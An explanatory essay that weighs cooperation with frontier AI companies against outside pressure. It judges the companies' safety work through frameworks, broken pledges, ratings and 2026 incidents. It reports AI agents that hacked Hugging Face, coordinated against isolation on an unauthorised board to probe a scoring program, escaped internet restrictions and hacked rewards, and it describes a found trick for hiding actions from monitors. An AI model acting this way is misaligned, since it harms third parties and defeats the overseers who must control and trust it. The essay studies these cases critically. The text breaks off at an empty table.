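# How beliefs about AI companies' safety work should shape the choice between cooperation and outside pressure

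## What is the choice between working with AI companies and pressing them from outside?

A handful of frontier companies train the most capable general AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm have to decide how to deal with these companies. Some take jobs there, give advice or test models before release. Others criticise the companies in public, demonstrate against them or ask legislatures to restrain them. The better course depends partly on how seriously and how well the companies work on safety, and outsiders can see only part of that work.

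### Alignment, safety frameworks and system cards

Alignment is the task of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including once it becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. The usual fear is that a company will build a system that can pursue goals for long stretches without help, and that its goals will differ somewhat from what its makers intended. The system would have a reason to behave well while watched, because its makers would correct the difference if they saw it. It would also have a reason to seize control once it could, because control over money, computers and people helps with almost any goal. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists for the research organisation FAR.AI. Seven accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it, while others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a slow loss of human influence.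 The worry extends beyond safety specialists. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on extinction or something similarly severe.

A company's alignment programme is the research and practice it devotes to this task. Outsiders learn about it mostly from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes what the model is for, how the company tested it and what the tests showed.

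Both began as voluntary practices, but California has since written them into law with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers that train with more than a set amount of computing power and have revenues above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, though the company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and it writes both the framework and the report itself. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the report, and that the largest developers must summarise their assessments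 of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

### The options, and who has to choose

Engagement means working for a company or cooperating with it. Outside pressure means making unsafe conduct more damaging to the company itself. Each covers several quite different activities, and some activities fit neither.

- A person can take a job. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic.
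- An outside body can do joint research with a company. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework, as a METR collaborator recalls in *Have we already lost?* (2026).
- An evaluator can test models by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models that companies let it see before release.
- Anyone can criticise in public. The same METR collaborator wrote that xAI had plausibly already violated its own safety policy by early 2026.
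- A group can protest, as PauseAI does when it demonstrates for a halt to frontier development, or organise a boycott and cost the company sales.
- Campaigners can lobby for law. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes a plan that he devised for the campaign group ControlAI. It puts the risk of extinction plainly to policymakers and the public, on the theory that most of them have never heard of it.
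- Researchers can work independently. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, looks for formal ways to predict what a neural network will do.

Even in that last case, independence from the companies is only partial. One commenter on *Have we already lost?* pointed out that most of the worrying behaviour does not appear in small models, so researchers without access to a frontier model are at a disadvantage. They also risk repeating work that a company has done but not published.

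The choice depends on who is making it. A researcher who takes a job at an AI company gains access to the strongest models but gives up some freedom to speak. McLean reports a complaint that contracts limit what staff may say about an employer, in some cases for life. A funder decides whether to support a group that works with the companies or one that keeps its distance, and may also decide whether to invest in a company. Campaign groups have little access to lose, but harsh language can make people less willing to listen to them, and at least one of McLean's interviewees thought that PauseAI's protests risked putting people off. An evaluator is perhaps in the most awkward position, because it needs access that the company can withdraw, yet its findings are of little use unless it is free to embarrass that company.

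### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of a choice like this. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when a firm they buy from, or an organisation they belong to, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or agitate for change from within, which he called voice. *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts that earlier political scientists had mostly studied voice, such as campaigns and protests, while economists had mostly studied exit, such as customers switching suppliers. Loyalty, the third term, makes people slower to leave. Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, considers it the weakest part of the scheme.

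The scheme fits insiders, the safety-minded employees of frontier companies, fairly well. Hirschman's own example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, and the school loses the people whose complaints would have had the most effect. A company whose most worried researchers resign could lose its most effective critics in the same way. Voice also requires that somebody in charge have a reason to listen. Adelman recalls a case Hirschman drew on, in which eighteenth-century European rulers began to heed their bankers once the bankers could move their money elsewhere. By the same logic, an alignment researcher whom a rival would gladly hire has more voice than one with nowhere to go. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes how, in technology companies where management has no such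 reason to listen, idealistic employees speak out and management dissolves their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Hirschman's scheme fits outsiders much worse. Most of them never worked for a frontier company, so they cannot resign from one, and a person who fears extinction gains nothing by switching to another chatbot, because the danger is the same for customers and non-customers. The scheme also has no term for entry, which is what the researcher with a job offer is considering. Finally, Hirschman's dissatisfied members want a declining organisation to recover, whereas some critics think that nobody should have founded the frontier companies.

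The consumer activist Ralph Nader was the closest thing to an outsider in Hirschman's world, and the two corresponded while Hirschman was working on the book. Nader built a public campaign on testimony from lawsuits over accidents in the Chevrolet Corvair, and helped bring about the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. He worked through the courts, the press and Congress, so he did not depend on Chevrolet's willingness to listen.

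People in AI also combine leaving and speaking up, which Hirschman tended to treat as alternatives. When the safety researcher Steven Adler announced his departure from OpenAI, he warned that even a company that wants to act responsibly is under pressure to speed up when others cut corners, and he asked the companies to be candid about the regulation they need (Fortune, 2025). According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left with public statements in one week of February 2026. The departing staff included a former head of safeguards research at Anthropic, who wrote that the world was in peril (CNN, 2026). People who resign this way give up their say inside the company but speak up from outside it. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman revised his view of speaking up as a burden on time and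 effort, prompted by the American protests of 1970 against the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State.

### How opinion moved from 2022 to 2026

Cooperation came easily at first, because people worried about AI had helped found the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting it, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless.

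In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that researchers who thought AI might end the world shared parties, friends and employers with the people building it. He said this looked as odd as climate activists and oil executives belonging to the same club, but he defended it. He argued that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies that could be shamed and let firms that cared less take the lead. He also said that the companies paid for real safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and that open hostility might turn AI researchers in general against AI safety.

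He illustrated the trade-off by asking whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He admitted that he had invented the dates, and that a thirty-year delay might allow enough progress in alignment to change the answer. His case therefore depended on his estimates of how much more careful the leading companies were than the ones behind them, and how little outside pressure would delay superintelligence. Someone could accept the rest of his argument and still choose a different strategy if they changed either estimate enough.

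Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 people in the field and asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Five said that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Three complained that the movement was too close to these companies, since researchers on a company's payroll may want that company to win. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good on balance, because ChatGPT had shown the public and politicians what was coming. Another, Daniel Filan, distinguished an inside game, in which people join an industry to make it more careful, from an outside game, in which they put pressure on it as environmentalists do on oil companies. He said AI safety mostly played the inside game, and he found it hard to tell which works.

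McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion and did not ask all of them about every topic, so "five of 17" means that at least five held the view and thought it worth raising. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and more pessimistic organisation, which probably makes the sample more favourable to the companies than the field was.

Most of the effort still went into working with the companies. The 2026 series *Have we already lost?* reconstructs the plan as its writer, who had helped to propose the first frameworks, understood it in mid-2024. Companies would promise to pause if tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and the pauses would give researchers more time. Researchers would meanwhile learn to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but not yet too powerful, even with methods that would fail on stronger ones,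 and use that work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon. In practice it meant heavy investment in Anthropic, as a place to do research and have a say in decisions, and in the tests on which the promises depended. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one circle, centred on the research hub Constellation, and that others in the field had deliberately maintained different plans.

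By January 2025 the ground had shifted enough for LintzA (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, to call many existing governance strategies obsolete. The reasons included Donald Trump's return to the presidency, signs that powerful AI would come sooner and the near-absence of catastrophic risk from mainstream debate. A year later *Have we already lost?* went through the damage:

- The conditional promises had not held. Most companies wrote looser frameworks than Anthropic's, many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and Anthropic itself relaxed its own.
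- Ambitious technical research, including the Alignment Research Center's, had not paid off in a big way.
- The US administration openly opposed "AI safety".
- Anthropic by then employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic was wrong about something important, or if money and status had bent its judgement, few people outside it could make up for the error.

Commenters disputed the last point. They noted that there are many safety organisations besides Anthropic, and said the claim looks false for policy work but more plausible for technical research.

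*Have we already lost?* nevertheless concludes that the answer is no. Its reasons for hope include a sceptical American public, the survival of safety teams, and Anthropic's position among the leading developers, which made plans that relied on the company more plausible than in 2024. The writer was also reassured that models seemed bad at covert action and had not tried to sabotage their developers. That reassurance now looks much weaker, because Nolan reports that models under internal test at OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

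Meanwhile, attention has moved towards governments. In 2026 Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, published *Introducing Plan A*, which presents a policy road map from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### The same alarm, opposite conclusions

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a long public post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to beat their rivals because they believed no rival would be as careful.

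Two colleagues who stayed confirmed part of this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was speaking for himself, wrote that the most senior employees worry most, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In Nolan's account, neither repeated the charge of irresponsibility, but the three hardly differ on the state of the science. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for the means to slow automated AI development.

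Researchers who stay at AI companies can still speak out. A commenter on the post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* opposed banning or pausing AI development but defended researchers' freedom to call for either, as part of the culture that OpenAI and its rivals should have. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further and argues that safety work at these companies does harm. One reader asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if less worried people took those jobs.

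## How can an outsider judge a company's safety work?

Hubinger and Marks see Anthropic's alignment programme from the inside, as Coxon did until he resigned. An outsider has to infer most of it from documents, promises, accidents and other people's reports, and can easily confuse effort, commitment and adequacy. Effort is how many people and how much computing power a company gives to safety. Commitment is whether the company acts on good safety work even when that costs money or causes delays. Adequacy is whether the work would succeed if the company followed it faithfully. A sincere programme can still be inadequate, as Hubinger's verdict on Anthropic suggests.

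### How much should one event change a belief?

A company committed to safety and one that only looks committed will do many of the same things. Both publish research and safety frameworks, because these reassure customers and help with recruitment. An event helps an outsider tell the two apart only if it is more likely at one kind of company than at the other. The most useful evidence is therefore an act that a committed company would find much easier to justify than an uncommitted one.

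Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.50 that a company is committed. The company then makes a costly pause in training. The outsider thinks a committed company would do this with probability 0.6 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.2. The new probability is:

(0.50 × 0.6) ÷ (0.50 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Later the company drops a safety pledge. A committed company might do that with probability 0.3, perhaps because the pledge was badly designed, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.6:

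(0.75 × 0.3) ÷ (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.225 ÷ 0.375 = 0.60

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The outsider ends up slightly more confident that the company is committed, because the pause was three times as likely at a committed company, while the broken pledge was only twice as likely at an uncommitted one.

The result depends on how freely the company acted. If it paused while under public investigation, an uncommitted company might well have done the same, say with probability 0.5. The pause then raises the probability that the company is committed only from 0.50 to about 0.55, and the dropped pledge lowers it to about 0.38. Publishing a safety framework is even weaker evidence. If 95 percent of committed companies and 80 percent of uncommitted ones would publish one, publication raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.54.

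An outsider can easily count the same evidence more than once or give old evidence too much weight. Ten news stories about one pause are one piece of evidence. A company's commitment to safety can change when its investors, leaders or rivals change, so an act from 2023 deserves less weight in 2026. The choice between cooperation and outside pressure depends both on the probability that the company is committed to safety and on what each strategy would achieve.

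### What companies publish about themselves

Published safety research is good evidence that a company is putting effort into safety, but it doesn't show much about how committed the company is. Methods that make a model follow its developer's intentions also make it a better product, and interesting papers help the company recruit researchers it would want anyway. A paper is stronger evidence of commitment when it embarrasses the company that paid for it, for instance by reporting that the company's own model deceives testers.

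System cards have a similar weakness. California now requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new model, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the fact that one exists. An outsider learns more from whether it includes results that could hurt sales. Cards also tend to come late, because staff may use a model well before its release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

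A safety framework should be a better test, since it commits a company to future conduct, but only if it has measurable thresholds and specifies who decides when a model crosses one. A company gives up little by publishing a framework without these, and the reviewers often found them missing. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release.

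A company can weaken even a more detailed framework. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of posts, Greenblatt criticised a last-minute change to Anthropic's security commitments as dubiously justified. He thought the remaining requirements were far too weak for a model able to speed up AI research, and he complained that outsiders had little way to tell whether the company complied. He also said that other companies had promised less. Anthropic's commitments can be too weak and still exceed those of other companies, but people who argue about Anthropic often consider only one of these points.

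Staff numbers and computing power would be the best measures of effort, because a chip running safety experiments cannot train the next product. Companies seldom publish these figures, and "safety" can mean anything from preventing an AI takeover to stopping a chatbot from swearing. Outsiders can sometimes notice when signs of safety work are missing. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

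Executives give up little by warning about catastrophe, but the pattern of who gives these warnings is somewhat informative. An employee of a frontier company once disputed a sceptic's claim that the warnings were marketing. The employee wrote that the companies that talked most about extinction were also the ones hiring safety researchers and supporting regulation, and that executives tended to grow quieter as commercial pressure increased. If the warnings were hype, we would expect executives to grow louder under that pressure. This is a fair argument that many people in the industry are sincerely worried, but a weaker one that their employers will accept large losses, since the quieter executives had evidently given in to commercial pressure.

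Departures are also better evidence about the person than about the company. Somebody who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning almost certainly means it, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity. But contented employees do not resign in public, and contracts may silence some of the unhappy ones. According to the index, Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, so if its staff rarely complained in public, that would be poor evidence that all is well there.

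### Promises kept and broken

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team would work on superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

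OpenAI probably did not mean to keep its pledge, since a company that did would not normally leave the team it had made the pledge to short of chips within the first year. OpenAI's defenders can say that the pledge ran until 2027, that it never specified a yearly amount and that safety research continued in other teams. The pledge also included no reporting requirement, so outsiders learnt how it was going from disappointed insiders.

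Anthropic's broken promise is harder to interpret. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with committing to third-party audits.

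The favourable view is that Anthropic replaced a promise it would probably have broken with a truthful account of what it would do. Pausing alone might also hand the lead to a less careful developer, which is Alexander's old argument for tolerating the leading companies. However, Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the pledge. A commitment to pause is useful only if it binds the company when pausing would set it back, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment as its models were approaching the dangerous range.

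The index's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports their complaint that the companies had moved the goalposts. When four companies retreat, competition probably explains more of it than anything specific to one company. The retreat should therefore lower confidence in voluntary pledges generally and have less effect on how the four companies rank against each other.

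Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each statement is conditional on rival companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause, so an uncommitted company could have made the same statements.

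In 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An uncommitted company would have been much less likely to refuse. But the refusal concerned military use, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment. The index's reviewers still criticised what they called Anthropic's questionable military engagements. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

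### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, each published a separate investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim was to discover how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

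To its credit, OpenAI let two critical outside bodies examine the episode and publish findings that made it look bad. But its disclosure is weaker evidence of commitment than a confession to something nobody else knew about, because it could hardly have kept quiet once the victim had gone public. The delay matters more for judging whether OpenAI's safety work is adequate. However sincere the company was, its monitoring wasn't good enough, because hundreds of agents had conspired on its own systems and it didn't connect them with the attack until a week after the attack ended.

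Other admissions followed, including Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches itself, but they went back to April, and the announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face had brought the subject wide press coverage.

Incident counts are unreliable evidence because a company that watches its models closely will find more trouble than one that does not look. An outsider who punishes every disclosure also gives companies a reason to stop looking. Legal investigators can avoid this problem by demanding records that a company did not choose to release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents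 showing a loss of control. He also accused OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI will have the chance to contest these allegations in court.

### Pauses and a shelved model

The incidents led to several pauses. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

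On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

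These decisions delayed OpenAI in a race where weeks matter, and a company indifferent to safety would have been tempted to ship. But models that attack other businesses endanger their maker legally and commercially, whatever it thinks about extinction risk. The pauses were also short and followed public embarrassment, and OpenAI chose when to resume. They probably justify an update closer to the one for the forced pause in the worked example than to the one for the free pause.

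The shelved model is better evidence, because OpenAI seems to have found that fault in its own tests before any outsider suffered from it. How much better depends on whether OpenAI then repaired the fault. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the second half of November, but an outsider would expect a delay of about a month whether OpenAI had repaired the fault or merely waited for attention to move on.

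Future pauses may be more expensive. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a halt there would now cost ordinary shareholders money, as well as founders and venture investors. That would make a voluntary halt less likely, but more impressive if it happened.

### Investigators inside the company

The pauses coincided with a new kind of evidence, gathered by outside researchers working inside OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher there, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Both worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security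 restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

A system card probably would not have contained this, and two people found it in three weeks. OpenAI got a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

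On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
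- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task.
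- Goodfire will analyse models during training, with OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

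Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right to conclude that the programme is welcome and its partners are credible, but that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from that promise, since it presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention the promise. He was more impressed when OpenAI later published figures on how well successive models predict text. Outsiders can use such figures to follow the pace of progress, and a company worried only about rivals would have reason to keep them private.

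Outsiders will soon learn little about a company from whether it has hired an outside assessor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to appoint external safety auditors. Once they all have one, outsiders will learn more from how much access each auditor has and whether it may publish its findings. A company that isn't committed to safety would try hard to avoid an auditor who may interview anyone and publish the results.

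### What the ratings measure

Few people have time to follow all this, so several organisations try to condense it into grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside specialists then graded the companies in six domains. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

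| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
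| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The column on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very capable systems, is the closest to this report's subject, but it counts for only a sixth of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+ in it. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from being more open and better governed, which does not make its alignment methods any more likely to work. Small changes in the letter grades deserve little attention. OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C since the winter edition, but its score is only 0.02 short of a C+.

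The index has larger gaps. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, has to assume official reports are true, and struggles to tell whether a company has bad practices or is just secretive. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, the pauses or the shelved model.

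Some indicators also reward agreement with the Future of Life Institute. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The institute says in a two-page summary that the index exists partly to put reputational pressure on companies. That is a legitimate aim, but it makes the index part of the outside pressure as well as a measurement. Mistral, which came last, objects that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models for anyone to download and modify, so it has less control over them afterwards, but this does not explain why it has published no safety framework.

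SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only the published frameworks. It asks how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them and who is responsible. In the July 2025 round, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and SaferAI considered none of them better than weak. These figures are older than the institute's grades, and SaferAI revised its ratings in July 2026. Readers can use this kind of rating to spot vague promises, but not to find out whether a company keeps its precise ones. SaferAI's method would have given OpenAI credit for its 20 percent pledge because the pledge included a number.

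Testing the models themselves avoids that problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, against 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 percent. Yet two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, a difference that a single "safety" score would have obscured.

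The figure for GPT-6.2 is some evidence that OpenAI repaired something, since the July attack began as an attempt to understand a scoring program. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and 25 scenarios are not many. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Low rates of cheating today are also weak evidence about a system clever enough to hide its cheating.

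### Does Google DeepMind have a plan for superintelligence?

People can read the same document and still disagree about a company. Google DeepMind set out its approach to safety in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrates on the dangers of people misusing an AI system and of a system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions.

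They propose two lines of defence against the latter. The first is to try to give the model the right goals. People judge its work with help from other AI systems, because they will miss things on their own once the model is more capable than they are. Developers train the model on those judgements and look for situations where it needs more of them for its good behaviour to carry over to new cases. In the second, developers assume the first has failed and treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

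Shah and colleagues think that AI could surpass people, that powerful systems might arrive by 2030 and that AI could greatly accelerate its own development. But they do not expect a large jump in ability without a comparable increase in computing power or research. Much of their approach depends on this assumption of continuity, which would let a company test its methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next. They therefore prepare for systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks, and leave "goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence" to future work.

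In 2026 Rohin Shah, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, argued online with a critic who focused on that last phrase. The critic doubted that the two lines of defence could handle superintelligence and asked whether there was a plan for it. Shah said he did not think it sensible to have a plan in the sense his critics meant. Speaking for himself and not the company, he said his approach was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the paper's methods could extend to superintelligence, and recalled that the disputed phrase referred to risks other than misalignment.

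The critic called this a very vague road map, and offered to bet at ten to one that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had early lists of their core problems and possible solutions. Shah answered that the paper was a plan by that standard. Another commenter wanted more from a plan, saying it should estimate how likely its main methods are to fail and say what the company or society should do then, including whether it would be too late to pause. Shah replied that people elsewhere do not demand this of plans. He guessed that the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked. The commenter checked and agreed that it had none, but said everyone could see that a deadlock would lead to an arms race. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could see what would follow if its oversight methods failed.

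They hardly disagreed about what the paper contains. Shah even accepted that describing it as "no plan" would be misleading rather than misinformed. He rejected outright the common claim that the company's plan is to have AI systems solve alignment for it. The paper mentions such help mainly among its background assumptions.

The right standard depends on the reader's purpose. The paper states its assumptions and what it leaves out, which should be fairly reassuring to someone who wants to know whether Google DeepMind is hiding its thinking. But it doesn't supply the commenter's contingencies, which someone would need to decide whether a government should let the company proceed. That omission is evidence of inadequacy, but only slight evidence of bad faith.

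Some severe critics judge a company's openness separately from the quality of its plans. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI strongly praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan but rejected the plan itself, which relied on imperfectly aligned AI to align later systems. Their colleague Rob Bensinger, who wrote up the statement, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reacted differently to the 2025 paper. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), he imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run people over, and calling this a long-term research challenge. Readers could take such an announcement as a sign that the company is honest, or as a reason for it to stop selling the cars.

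In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He was more concerned about the difficulty of putting known safety measures into practice inside a company with competing demands. If he is right, even an excellent paper leaves open the main question of who can insist on those measures when they delay a product. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not determine whether Google DeepMind had a body that could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

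## Which beliefs about a company change the best strategy?

People who call a frontier company "bad at safety" may mean that its leaders do not care, that they care but misjudge the problem, or that they would be more careful if they faced less pressure from rivals. Each of these problems calls for a different strategy.

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that its technical staff feel more responsibility than staff elsewhere, but that even they badly underestimate how hard the problems are. He thinks OpenAI's troubles go deeper. He quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. Robinson thinks the companies are not nearly careful enough, and that people should look past particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. If he is right, a new law will achieve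 less than its supporters hope, and people who can change how a company works from day to day will achieve more.

### Six beliefs behind one complaint

At least six beliefs can lie behind the complaint, and they favour different options.

| Question about the company | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
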